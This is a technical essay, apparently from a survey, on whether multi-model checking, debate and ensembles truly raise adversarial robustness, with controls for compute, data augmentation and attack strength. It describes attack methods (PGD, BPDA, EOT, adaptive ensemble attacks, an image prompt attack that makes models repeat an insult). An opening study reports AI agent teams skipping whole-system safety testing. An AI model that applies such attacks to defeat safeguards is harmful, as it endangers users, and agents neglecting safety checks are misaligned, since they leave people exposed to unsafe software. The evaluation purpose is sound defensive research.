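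The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The difference was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, 36 points with Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two of the less capable models. On a second task, which involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five, at 3 points. Using a more capable model therefore does not reliably reduce the difference between teams and single agents.

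Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Each programmer had one part of the program to write. Compared with single agents, teams less often tested the whole program on real data, less often discovered that it was missing patients, and less often tried to fix the problem when they did. Single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams across the five models. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The same behaviours explained much less of the difference on the news task.

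Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements consistently brought the teams up to the level of a single agent.

The most reliable remedy was to give one agent responsibility for the whole program's safety and authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for all the agents at the start. Together, these measures raised the sepsis score by an average of 32 points, to slightly above the score of a single agent. The agents shared a goal and nobody attacked them, so the experiment does not show how a team would perform if an attacker could mislead the agent in charge of safety.

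## Separating checking from ensembling and extra computation

The fourth premise is that the measured gain comes from the checking. Replacing one model with five that check one another also changes several other things, each of which can raise measured robustness without any checking. Rejection and extra training data can raise it too, and need their own controls.

### What else changes when one model becomes five

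Averaging cancels some of the random variation in the models' outputs. Horváth and colleagues got larger certified radii from averaging alone, even with networks that differed only in their random starting values. A gain can therefore be attributed to checking only if checking beats a plain average or vote by the same models. Language models also vary from one answer to the next, so the tester should compare a mixed group with repeated answers from a single model to separate the benefit of asking different models from the benefit of asking several times.

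Five models also have about five times the parameters of one. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that average attack success rates on image models fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. On that trend, a single model five times as large would have a rate about 9 points lower. The average covers random perturbations, masks and corrupted pictures but not gradient attacks such as PGD, so size may help less against a determined attacker. The control for this is a single model that uses as much computation as the whole group.

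Higher clean accuracy raises robust accuracy even when the attack success rate stays the same. If an attack turns half of the correct answers wrong, a model with 90% clean accuracy has 45% robust accuracy and a group with 94% has 47%, although the group is no better at resisting the attack. Reporting clean accuracy and attack success rate for both systems can show this effect.

A group of models can be more robust than its average member but less robust than its best. If five models have robust accuracies of 55%, 40%, 40%, 40% and 40%, a group that reaches 52% is nine points better than the average member and three points worse than the best. The best member alone is therefore a necessary control, as the support vector machine in MODEF showed.

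Each attack step also takes more computation as the number of models grows. Even when a group and a single model face the same number of steps, too few steps can make the group look more robust than it is. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) averaged two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and attacked them within the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. After 20 steps, the pair classified 38% of images correctly and a single network 9%. After 500 steps, the pair was down to 2% and the single network to 4%, so the second network had only slowed the attack. A tester should keep adding steps until accuracy stops falling, and should let the attacker's total computation grow with the group.

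Slowing attacks has some value, but the defender has to run five models on every input, even when no one is attacking. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that when attackers and defenders both double their computation, with the defenders using adversarial training, attacks succeed more often. The attackers' advantage shrank as the models grew.

### Ensembles and larger single models

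Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether an ensemble offers anything that a larger single network does not. In one test, they compared the averaged predictions of four ResNet-18 networks with those of a single WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of similar design. They measured the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, where lower is better. Both scored about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer and harder set of test images.

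The four networks and the one wide network also outperformed a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images, so they seem to have fixed much the same mistakes. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer images, about as high as one would expect between two equally accurate ensembles.

For the Brier score $B$, the gain from averaging $k$ models is exactly the amount by which they disagree:

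$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} B(f_i) - B(\bar{f}) = \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

Here $\bar{f}$ is the average prediction and $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is the variance of the members' predictions around it. Disagreement therefore makes the average prediction score better than a typical member's, even if nobody inspects the disagreement or acts on it.

Disagreement also added little to the members' own uncertainty as a warning that an image was unfamiliar. The members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but each was also less certain about them. When Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones.

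The study measured effective robustness, which is how much better a system does on a new set of images than its accuracy on ordinary test images predicts. The two accuracies are usually closely related, so plotting them for many networks gives roughly a straight line, and an effectively robust system lies above it. With 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models for comparison, ensembles fell on the same line as single networks, and the coefficients of the fitted lines differed by at most 1%. Ensembles that mixed different architectures did no better.

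These tests used newly collected pictures and ordinary corruptions such as blur and fog, with no attacker. The result does not carry over directly to adversarial attacks, because clean accuracy is a poor guide to robust accuracy. In Grefenstette and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training lowered a network's clean accuracy from 95% to 84% but raised its accuracy after 500 steps of PGD from 4% to 44%. Abe and colleagues' work is a good reason to require a larger single model as a control, but it does not show how that comparison would turn out under attack.

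### The same comparison under attack

Grefenstette and colleagues ran the comparison with adversarially trained networks. They widened a single network until it had roughly as many parameters as two, and attacked every system for 500 steps:

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 84% | 44% |
| One network with twice the parameters | 85% | 47% |
| Two networks trained separately, then averaged | – | 47% |
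| Two networks trained together, then averaged | 87% | 52% |

Doubling the parameters raised accuracy under attack by three points. Splitting those parameters between two separately trained networks added nothing more under PGD and two points under a similar attack. The larger gain, five points, came from training the two networks together on perturbations made for their average. Higher clean accuracy explains only about one of those points, since the wide network would have reached 48% if its clean accuracy had been 87% and attacks had succeeded against it at the same rate as before. The joint gain is therefore real, but it came from training, and neither network checked the other.

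When networks are trained together, the best member can be too easy a baseline for the group to beat. In one jointly trained group of four, the members had robust accuracies between 24% and 44% on their own, while the group reached about 49%. One member was only 49% accurate even on clean inputs. The members had evidently been trained as parts of a larger model, not to work alone.

A single model can also become more robust through better use of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. Their largest run raised the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from about 71% to 73.7%. This gain is similar to the 2.5 points that Devvrit and colleagues obtained from a vote of three robust models.

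Giving a group of models and a single model the same number of parameters is not enough for a fair test. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total computation, beat it by about one point. If a group outperforms a single model whose size is similarly ill-suited to its training computation, the advantage may disappear once the single model is trained better.

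Single models do not improve without limit, however. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues' curves level off near 90%. People also begin to fail at about that level, because some of the altered pictures no longer look like their original class. When a larger model adds so little, a group of models could still be a better use of additional computation.

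McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, tested whether spending more computation on each answer protects single models that read both images and text. They used PGD to try to make the models repeat an insult written in a picture, and measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model resists better. For the model with the most adversarial training, an instruction to ignore text in the picture raised the loss after 300 PGD steps from 12.4 to 21.1. The instruction made almost no difference for a moderately robust model, and it did not stop the attack from succeeding against a model with no adversarial training.

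In another test, repeating a protective instruction many times made the robust model even harder to attack. Repetition is a crude way to make a model do more computation, so a group of robust language models might do well only because it processes more text per answer. The control is to give one of those models the same amount of computation as the whole group, used for longer reasoning or for reviewing its own answer. Chern and colleagues included a control of this kind, self-revision, in their experiments with debates about harmful requests.

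### Debate against a plain vote

Debate adds discussion to a vote, so the two are easy to separate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of a small language model answer questions from seven collections, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. They counted the votes before any discussion, then again after the agents had read and revised one another's answers. The table gives average accuracy:

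| System | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

With both Qwen and Llama, two rounds of debate beat a single agent, but a plain vote did better than debate. Without the vote for comparison, the discussion would have seemed to explain debate's gain over the single agent. Much of the vote's lead with Qwen came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and debate scored 76%. Without arithmetic, the two are level for Qwen at about 73%, and the vote leads by 2.5 points for Llama. It is safer to conclude that discussion added nothing on average than that it always does harm.

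Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of how agents change their minds. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and chooses an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After reading the other agents' answers, it adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. Suppose an agent's weights add up to $S$ and it gives the right answer with probability $p$. If it reads $n$ answers that are each right with the same probability, its expected probability of being right after the round is

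$$\frac{pS + np}{S+n} = p$$

On average, right answers raise an agent's accuracy exactly as much as wrong answers lower it. Its accuracy is therefore a martingale, meaning that the expected next value equals the present value. Accuracy may rise or fall in an individual debate, but discussion does not raise it on average, and the gain over a single agent comes from the vote.

The result depends on agents only counting answers. If an agent could tell a sound proof from a plausible mistake, it would give the proof more weight, and the expected probability of a correct answer would rise. The result also requires the other agents to be right, on average, as often as the agent that reads them. An attacker breaks this condition. If one of the $n$ answers comes from an adversary that is always wrong, the expected probability falls from $p$ to $p(S+n-1)/(S+n)$, which is $0.9p$ when $S$ and $n$ are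 both 5.

To estimate the benefit of better judgement, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers. With Qwen, this raised accuracy after five rounds to 82.9%, well above the plain vote. A real system has no answer key, so they also tried steering agents towards the majority answer. Two versions of this reached 75.2% and 75.8%, better than ordinary debate but below the plain vote.

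### Comparisons at equal budgets

A vote of five answers uses much less computation than a debate among five agents. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) explains when such an unequal comparison is still informative. If a simpler system uses no more resources than the group and does at least as well, the group has gained nothing from communication. A gain can be credited to communication only if the group beats a simpler system that uses at least as many resources. Choi and colleagues' vote meets the resource requirement for showing no gain, because it uses only the answers that the agents give before the debate starts.

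The extra cost of debate comes partly from reading. With $K$ agents and $T$ rounds, counting the initial answers as a round, a debate uses as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as

$$KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent answers, where $r$ is the share of each independent answer's tokens that the model writes instead of reads. Five agents that revise their answers once use as many tokens as 20 independent answers if the question and the answer are equally long. A designer who wants to credit such a debate with a gain should therefore compare it with a vote of about 20 answers, not five.

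Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these rules to nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a group had beaten a single run of one model. In 53 of those, the advantage disappeared when the group was compared with repeated samples instead. Groups were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than repeated samples or systems with matched budgets.

The result can depend on which measure of computation is matched between the group and the single agent. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) matched the tokens that the agents wrote, including hidden reasoning and messages. In its pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so matching total tokens would mostly have penalised the group for reading the same prompts several times. A tester who cares about cost or delay would match that instead.

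*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave a single agent and five kinds of multi-agent group the same limit on reasoning tokens, on questions that required combining several facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and debate averaged 38.8%. With 10,000, the difference was less than a percentage point. Debate did better than the single agent in some cases, such as with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions, but systems with the same limit may use different numbers of tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a group whose agents worked in sequence wrote about twice as much reasoning as the single agent under the same limit.

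Tran and Kiela argue on theoretical grounds that agents' messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the material the agents were given, so an ideal reader of all that material would do at least as well alone. Real models are not ideal readers, and Tran and Kiela found an exception when they replaced 70% of the words in the input with random ones. In that test, the sequential group clearly beat the single agent. Attackers choose their changes more carefully than this, so the result is only a hint that a group may cope better with corrupted text.

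### Groups of different models

Copies of one model share most of their weaknesses, so mixed groups are a fairer test of discussion. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared three-round debates among three agents with votes of nine independent answers. When all the agents used the same model, debate averaged 84.4% over 23 models and four tasks, compared with 84.8% for the vote and 80.4% for a single agent. Across 80 mixed teams, debate reached 88.4%, and a vote of nine answers from each team's three models reached 89.4%.

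Discussion helped the mixed teams somewhat. In ten of them, accuracy rose from 84.6% before discussion to 87.2% after the first exchange, then stayed level. Mixed teams also overturned 64% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 43% for teams of one model. These agents evidently did more than count answers, contrary to the martingale model. Reading one another's answers worked better than a vote over three answers, but collecting six more answers worked at least as well.

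Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that had made debate look worse than it was. Some transcripts had grown longer than the models could read, and the software had cut them off without warning. Correcting this removed a 1.8-point deficit in one comparison.

Other results for mixed groups are more favourable, but lack some of the controls. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), agents trained for debate gained 5.0 points on average from discussion when the group combined two base models, but the most accurate group used only one. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed groups occasionally beat the best single-model group, but usually scored between the best and the worst. A designer who compared a mixed group only with the average of its members would often see a gain that they could match by choosing the best model.

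Voting is a poor control for creative work, where no two answers are the same. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), debate among five different models scored 85.6 for quality on one task, compared with 79.2 for a vote. But debate lets agents combine and rewrite ideas, which voting doesn't allow because it only chooses among existing answers. For such tasks, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing debate with a single extra call to a model that reads all the independent drafts and writes a final answer, using the same total computation.

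None of these equal-budget comparisons included an attacker. They show that gains in accuracy often don't require discussion between models. The same could well be true of gains in robustness, but nobody can infer that from accuracy alone. A debate might score a point lower on ordinary questions and still be better at exposing a planted falsehood.

### When the cause of the gain matters

A user may reasonably reply that the cause doesn't matter. If five models together resist attacks better than any single model the user can afford, the user should run all five. Abe and colleagues similarly concede that ensembling is a simple and reliable way to improve a network, and that training one large network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

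In Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, debate was about as accurate as the vote but used 3.4 times as many tokens and took 1.6 times as long. A user who knows that the improvement comes from the vote can skip the discussion and either save the money or spend it on more answers.

The source of the gain also affects how the system will fare against new attacks. If the gain came from one member that the attack was not designed for, it may vanish once an attacker includes that member. If it came from an attack that stopped too early, an attacker with a faster computer can remove it. A gain from adversarial training should last longer against similar perturbations, but it may also fail against other kinds. The original test can give the same score in all these cases.

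Finally, a designer needs to know what caused an improvement before deciding what to build next. Grefenstette and colleagues' best pair of networks reached 52%. A designer who credited that result to having two networks might train two more separately and average their outputs, but would get 47%, because the improvement depended on attacking and training the pair as one model.

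## Separating checking from data augmentation

Designers often make the models in a group differ by altering the training data differently for each one. For example, one classifier might learn from blurred photographs and another from rotated ones. This is a form of data augmentation, which means adding altered or generated examples to the training data. It may make the models fail on different inputs, which helps when they vote. It may also make each model harder to fool by itself, which helps whether or not they vote.

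Suppose one classifier trained on the original photographs has a robust accuracy of 40%, and a group of five classifiers, each trained on a different kind of altered photograph, reaches 54%. If a single classifier trained on all five kinds would have reached 52%, then using a group added only two of the 14 points. Comparing the group only with the first classifier would not show this.

### What each kind of augmentation does under attack

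The most common alterations are small random crops and mirror images, which teach a classifier that a dog is still a dog when it moves a few pixels or faces the other way. On their own they probably give little protection, because the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described can survive a shift or a flip, but they make adversarial training work better. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave a robust accuracy of 42.3% with no augmentation and 53.7% with random crops, at the usual budget of 8/255. Without enough variety in the images, adversarial training overfits, meaning that robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on new ones.

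In ensemble adversarial training, which Florian Tramèr and others introduced in 2017, the designer computes perturbations against several fixed models and adds the perturbed examples to the training data of one new model. Only the new model runs after training, so no other model checks its predictions. The method suits defending against attacks that transfer from other models, but an attacker who has the new model's weights can compute new perturbations that were not in its training data.

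DVERGE applies a related idea to every network in an ensemble, so some of the robustness its ensembles kept under the MORA attack may come from what each network learned from the extra examples. Testing a single network trained on all of those examples would show how much.

A designer can also alter the input at test time, for instance by blurring or compressing it. This may remove part of a perturbation, or it may only hide the gradient from the attacker. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) notes that RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, excludes defences that rely on randomness at test time because adaptive attacks frequently break them.

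### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Training on noisy images makes a classifier better at noisy images, and it is tempting to read this as robustness in general. The linear example shows why it need not be. An attacker who spends a perturbation of length $r$ entirely along the model's weakest direction reduces the correct label's lead by $r$. Random noise of the same length points mostly in other directions, and in an image with $d$ pixel values it typically changes the lead by only

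$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so random noise must be about 55 times as large in L2 norm as a chosen perturbation to have the same typical effect. A classifier can therefore remain accurate under clearly visible noise and still fail under a perturbation too small to see.

Accuracy under noise also averages over perturbations, while robust accuracy depends on the worst one. If the perturbations that fool a model fill one millionth of the allowed set, a tester who tries 1,000 random ones has about a 0.1% chance of finding any. PGD instead follows the gradient towards them. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) likewise point out in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* that randomly sampling from an image generator is unlikely to produce an adversarial image, and that even strong gradient-free attacks need thousands of queries to find one.

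Randomized smoothing uses noise to provide provable protection, but only against perturbations up to a certain size. A single CIFAR-10 network that Horváth and colleagues trained on noisy images had an average certified radius of 0.54, while a budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74.

### What one model gains from more training data

Before 2021, several research groups tried stronger augmentation in adversarial training and found that it did not help. Rebuffi and colleagues got an improvement by combining weight averaging with CutMix, which replaces a patch of one image with a patch from another. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses the averaged network at the end. CutMix alone reached about the same peak robust accuracy as ordinary crops, but it prevented the late decline that overfitting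 causes, so the average no longer included weights from a period when the network was getting worse. With a large network, robust accuracy rose from 57.1% to 60.1%.

Gowal and colleagues went further and generated new images without using any outside data. They trained an image generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, used the classifier to label the generated images, and then adversarially trained a robust classifier on the real and generated images together.

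The paper also gives three conditions under which this should succeed. The labelling classifier must be accurate on realistic images, the generator must rarely produce images that are adversarial to that classifier, and the generated images must cover the full range of real images. If the robust classifier is large enough, the generated images need not be realistic on average. Even blurry images drawn from a simple statistical fit to each class raised a smaller network's robust accuracy by 0.9 points. In practice, the labels need not be perfect either. The large network still reached 59.8% with a labelling classifier that was right only 74% of the time.

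Later work builds on this recipe. The table shows results for one network design, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Huang and colleagues report the last result, which comes from work published in 2023.

| Added to adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random crops | 57.1% |
| CutMix | 60.1% |
| 1 million generated images | 63.6% |
| 100 million generated images | 66.1% |
| 50 million images from a better generator | 70.7% |

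A single design therefore gained more than 13 points, mostly from its training data, though longer training accounts for some of the gain. Huang and colleagues report that, for a smaller network, doubling the training time on a million generated images added 0.6 points. Then moving to 20 million images and tripling the training time added another 3.4 points.

Huang and colleagues' best model, a vision transformer, reached 72.0% with 50 million generated images and an extra training objective that pulls its inner representations towards those of the image generator. Without that objective it reached 71.3%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) took 98 models for this budget from RobustBench. The most robust of them has a robust accuracy of 75.3% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. The best ordinary classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, so the most robust model is still about six points less accurate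 on unattacked images.

The gains are smaller on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues gained 0.9 points there from generated images, and Huang and colleagues' figures show gains of 4.9 and 3.3 points for two newer networks, at a budget of 4/255.

A change in training data can easily shift results by several times the 2.5 points that Devvrit and colleagues gained from a vote, so even a small difference in data between a group of models and its baseline can outweigh the group's contribution.

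### ATHENA and its 72 transformations

Work by He and colleagues had shown that small combinations of weak defences fail. Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) responded in *ATHENA* by combining many. They used 72 transformations for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, including rotations, shifts, blurring, compression and added noise. For each transformation, they trained one classifier on images altered that way. At test time, each classifier receives the input altered by its own transformation, and the system takes a vote or an average. The classifiers therefore differ in both their training data and their test inputs.

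Meng and colleagues first attacked only an undefended classifier and passed the altered images to the group. Under one such static attack on CIFAR-100, the average of the members' outputs was wrong on 34.6% of images, compared with 50.4% for an adversarially trained classifier. A member picked at random was wrong on 52.3%. Combining the members clearly reduced errors here, because the typical member was no better than the adversarially trained classifier.

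Variety also mattered under static attacks. Groups that used only rotations or only shifts usually made more errors than groups that mixed many kinds of transformation, and the difference was largest on CIFAR-100. This comparison comes close to holding the augmentation fixed, but each member of the rotation group used a different angle, so even that group mixed the two effects.

The next test was an adaptive attack, which perturbs the image to fool one member, checks which others now fail too, and moves on to a member that still classifies it correctly, until it has fooled enough of them or the image has changed too much. The altered images fooled the CIFAR-100 vote 7.4% of the time under the tightest limit on that change and 71.8% of the time under the loosest. Under the loosest limit, the successful images fooled an average of 18 of the 22 members. The attack used the one-step fast gradient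 sign method to fool each member, so a stronger method might have needed smaller changes.

Meng and colleagues argue that making attacks harder is itself a benefit. The strongest images took 34 seconds each to compute, 170 times as long as in the static attack, and they were heavily distorted. On MNIST, a separate detector caught 89.8% of the images made by the adaptive attack. But this was Feinman's detector, which He and colleagues had already evaded, and the attacker was not trying to evade it here.

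The baselines were an undefended classifier, adversarial training and randomized smoothing. None of them used the transformed images for training, so the results don't show how much a single classifier would have gained from training on them.

### Did the transformations or the ensemble help?

In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) studied this question using an early version of ATHENA's design and small networks trained on MNIST. They divided the 72 transformations into 14 that are exactly reversible, such as shifts, flips and quarter turns, and 58 that lose information, such as blurring and compression.

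The reversible transformations gave the models little independence. PGD perturbations made for one model fooled another 59.7% of the time on average. When Liao and colleagues attacked one model and passed the images to the reversible ensemble, the ensemble's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 32.6%, averaged over the choice of model and five ways of combining the answers. An attacker would choose the model trained on images shifted up and to the left, because attacking it lowered the ensemble's accuracy the most, to 15.7%.

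They also combined the perturbations made for each member. DeepFool, an attack that looks for very small changes, left the vote more than 99% accurate when it targeted one member. Combining its perturbations for all 14 members reduced the vote's accuracy to between 16% and 41%, depending on how they were combined.

For the irreversible transformations, Liao and colleagues used only perturbations made for a separate model trained on unaltered images. The table gives accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.3 of the pixel range, when a random member answers and when all the members vote:

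| Members | Random member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 14 reversible | 34.3% | 33.2% |
| 14 irreversible | 36.7% | 50.8% |
| 28 irreversible | 42.6% | 51.2% |
| 42 irreversible | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| 56 irreversible | 43.6% | 48.9% |

They concluded that the limited robustness came mainly from the irreversible transformations and not from combining many models. The first half of that conclusion fits the table, since changing the type of transformation raised the vote by almost 18 points with the number of members held at 14. Quadrupling the number of irreversible members then produced no further gain.

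The second half is less convincing. Across the four irreversible groups, a random member averaged 40.0% and the vote averaged 49.6%, so voting seems to have added nearly ten points. It added nothing in the reversible group. Most likely, irreversible transformations made the models fail on different images, which allowed voting to correct some of their errors. The flat result from 14 members to 56 doesn't contradict this, because when errors are correlated, most of the benefit of a vote comes from the first few members, as Kohli's formula shows. Liao and colleagues did not test irreversible groups smaller than 14.

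The random-member scores are noisy, which limits how strongly they can support this argument. A mixed group of 14 reversible and 14 irreversible members scored 55.3% with a random member, although neither kind scored close to that on its own. On a similar collection of clothing images, every majority vote scored between 9% and 13% under PGD, and the irreversible group's advantage shrank to less than three points.

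There is a more serious problem with the 50%. Liao and colleagues held that their adaptive attacks could not work on irreversible transformations, because the attacker cannot carry a perturbation of the blurred image back to the original. Their attacks did need that step, but PGD does not. For a classifier $f$ that receives the transformed image $t(x)$, the chain rule gives the gradient the attacker wants:

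$$\nabla_x J\left(f(t(x)),y\right) = \left(\frac{\partial t}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \nabla_z J\left(f(z),y\right), \qquad z = t(x)$$

This requires only knowing how the transformed image changes when the original does. A Gaussian blur, for example, destroys detail irreversibly, but its derivative is easy to compute because each blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours. The attacker can use BPDA when a transformation blocks the gradient and EOT when it makes the gradient vary.

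The irreversible ensemble was therefore never tested against the kind of attack that defeated the reversible one. Some of its advantage may be gradient masking, and the 50% is best read as an upper limit on its robust accuracy. Meng and colleagues' adaptive attacks on groups that included irreversible transformations support this reading. Their attack that averaged gradients across members succeeded more often as the attacker learned about more of the members.

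### Two controls for the training data

Separating these effects takes two controls that ATHENA's comparisons lacked. One is a single model trained on the pooled data, meaning every altered image that any member of the group received. The other is a group whose members all receive the same augmentation and differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training images. Together with the usual baseline and the group under test, they make four systems:

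| System | Training data | What the step from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Original images | – |
| One model | Pooled altered images | Augmentation |
| Group | Pooled altered images for every member | Combining several models |
| Group | A different alteration for each member | Making the members differ through their data |

If the fourth system does no better than the third, giving each model its own alteration was unnecessary. If the third does no better than the second, using a group of models was also unnecessary. Any checking step should be added to the fourth system and compared with the same system using a plain vote.

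For a fair comparison, the pooled model should have the same total computation as the group, and perhaps a larger network, because it has to learn from 72 versions of every image while each ATHENA member learned from one. If the group also alters its inputs at test time, the pooled model should classify the same altered copies and average its answers. Otherwise the second row would lack the test-time alterations that the fourth row has. The tester must also attack all four systems adaptively, through whatever transformations they use.

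Rebuffi and colleagues came close to running part of this comparison. They trained pairs of networks with identical augmentation, averaged each pair's predictions and attacked the result on CIFAR-10:

| Augmentation | One network | Average of two networks | One network with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 53.7% | 55.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | 52.5% | 56.4% | 57.5% |

Two networks beat one even though both received the same augmentation, so networks don't need different data to benefit from being combined. The pair gained about two points with crops and almost four with CutMix, although CutMix made the single network slightly worse. Augmentation and combination evidently interact, so measuring each separately and adding the results would give the wrong total.

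A single network nevertheless has the best score in the table. Rebuffi and colleagues explain this using three snapshots of a CutMix network from the same training run. All three had about the same robust accuracy, but on 10,000 test images each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. Averaging the weights captured much of the benefit of combining such networks, and the result takes no more compute to run than any other single network. A designer who compared the CutMix pair with an ordinary network trained on crops would have attributed the 2.7-point gain to having two models, but one model with the same training data and averaged weights did better than both.

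## Designing a test that the claim could fail

Suppose a system uses cross-verification in the strict sense to combine the predictions of five image classifiers. Each classifier labels the image, and if at least four agree, the system returns their label. Otherwise, each classifier also labels ten slightly shifted copies of the image, and the system returns the most common label overall. A useful test must be able to show that this extra step adds nothing, so the tester has to define failure before running any attack.

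### Writing down the claim first

As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argued in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, either no experiment can contradict the claim or almost any experiment can. For the five classifiers, the tester could write down these terms:

- The attacker wants any wrong label.
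- One perturbed image reaches all five classifiers, and the system makes the shifted copies from that same image.
- The attacker knows the weights, the checking rule and the shifts.
- The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range.
- The check must raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least 2 percentage points over a plain vote with the same training data and computation.
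- The check must not lower clean accuracy by more than 1 point.
- If the 95% confidence interval for the gain in robust accuracy lies entirely below 2 points, the claim is false. If it lies entirely above 2 points, the claim has survived. Otherwise the test is undecided.

Requiring a gain of 2 points is a judgement about how much improvement justifies the extra running time. A check that doubles the running time should have to produce a larger gain than one that adds a tenth. The tester should also fix the number of test images in advance, and the designer should stop adjusting the system before anyone runs it on those images. Otherwise the designer can keep changing the four-label threshold until the system happens to do well on them.

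The attacker must also keep to the stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues point out that a successful attack outside it may be important research but does not break the defence. A perturbation of 16/255 is outside this claim's threat model, so it doesn't refute the claim even if it fools the five classifiers.

### The systems to compare

The tester needs a series of systems in which each differs from the one before in a single respect. Here are invented results for the example:

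| System | Robust accuracy | Gain over the row above | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 38% | – | – |
| One model trained on the pooled altered images | 44% | 6 points | Data augmentation |
| One larger model with the same data and the group's total computation | 47% | 3 points | Computation |
| Plain vote of five models with the same data and computation | 48% | 1 point | Combining models |
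| The same five models with the check | 52% | 4 points | Checking |

Reporting only the first and last rows would show a gain of 14 points, but checking accounts for only 4 of them. The sizes of the other steps depend partly on their order, because augmentation and combination interact, but the claim concerns only the last step, checking.

That step is a fair comparison only if the plain vote uses as much computation as the check. If the check sends 30% of attacked images for a second look at ten shifted copies, each classifier labels an average of three extra copies per image. In the plain vote, each classifier should therefore label the original and three shifted copies of every image. Otherwise the 4 points might come from labeling shifted copies, which doesn't require comparing models.

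A sham check is a useful addition. It also sends 30% of images for the second look, but picks them at random. If it scores as well as the real check, disagreement did not help choose which images needed a second look.

Some designs need more baselines, such as the strongest model in the group on its own. If the models were trained on differently altered versions of the data, another such baseline is a plain vote among models trained that way. If the check can reject images instead of classifying them, the comparison also needs a single model that rejects the same number of clean images.

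### Comparing the systems image by image

The 4-point gain could still be luck. Suppose the tester used 1,000 images and attacked both the plain vote and the system with the check on each one:

| | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the plain vote | 450 | 30 |
| Wrong with the plain vote | 70 | 450 |

The two systems had the same outcome on 900 images, which therefore give no reason to prefer either. The check saved 70 images that the vote lost, and lost 30 that the vote got right. If the check made no real difference, each of these 100 images would be equally likely to fall on either side. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, computes

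$$z = \frac{70-30}{\sqrt{70+30}} = 4$$

By chance alone, a value this far from zero would occur less than once in 10,000 tests.

Testers often compare the two percentages as if they came from separate sets of images. The calculation is then

$$z = \frac{0.52-0.48}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.52\times0.48}{1000}+\dfrac{0.48\times0.52}{1000}}} \approx 1.8$$

which falls short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The same data give a much weaker result because this calculation includes the variation between easy and hard images, which affects both systems equally. Keeping the result for each image costs nothing and can save the tester from dismissing a real gain.

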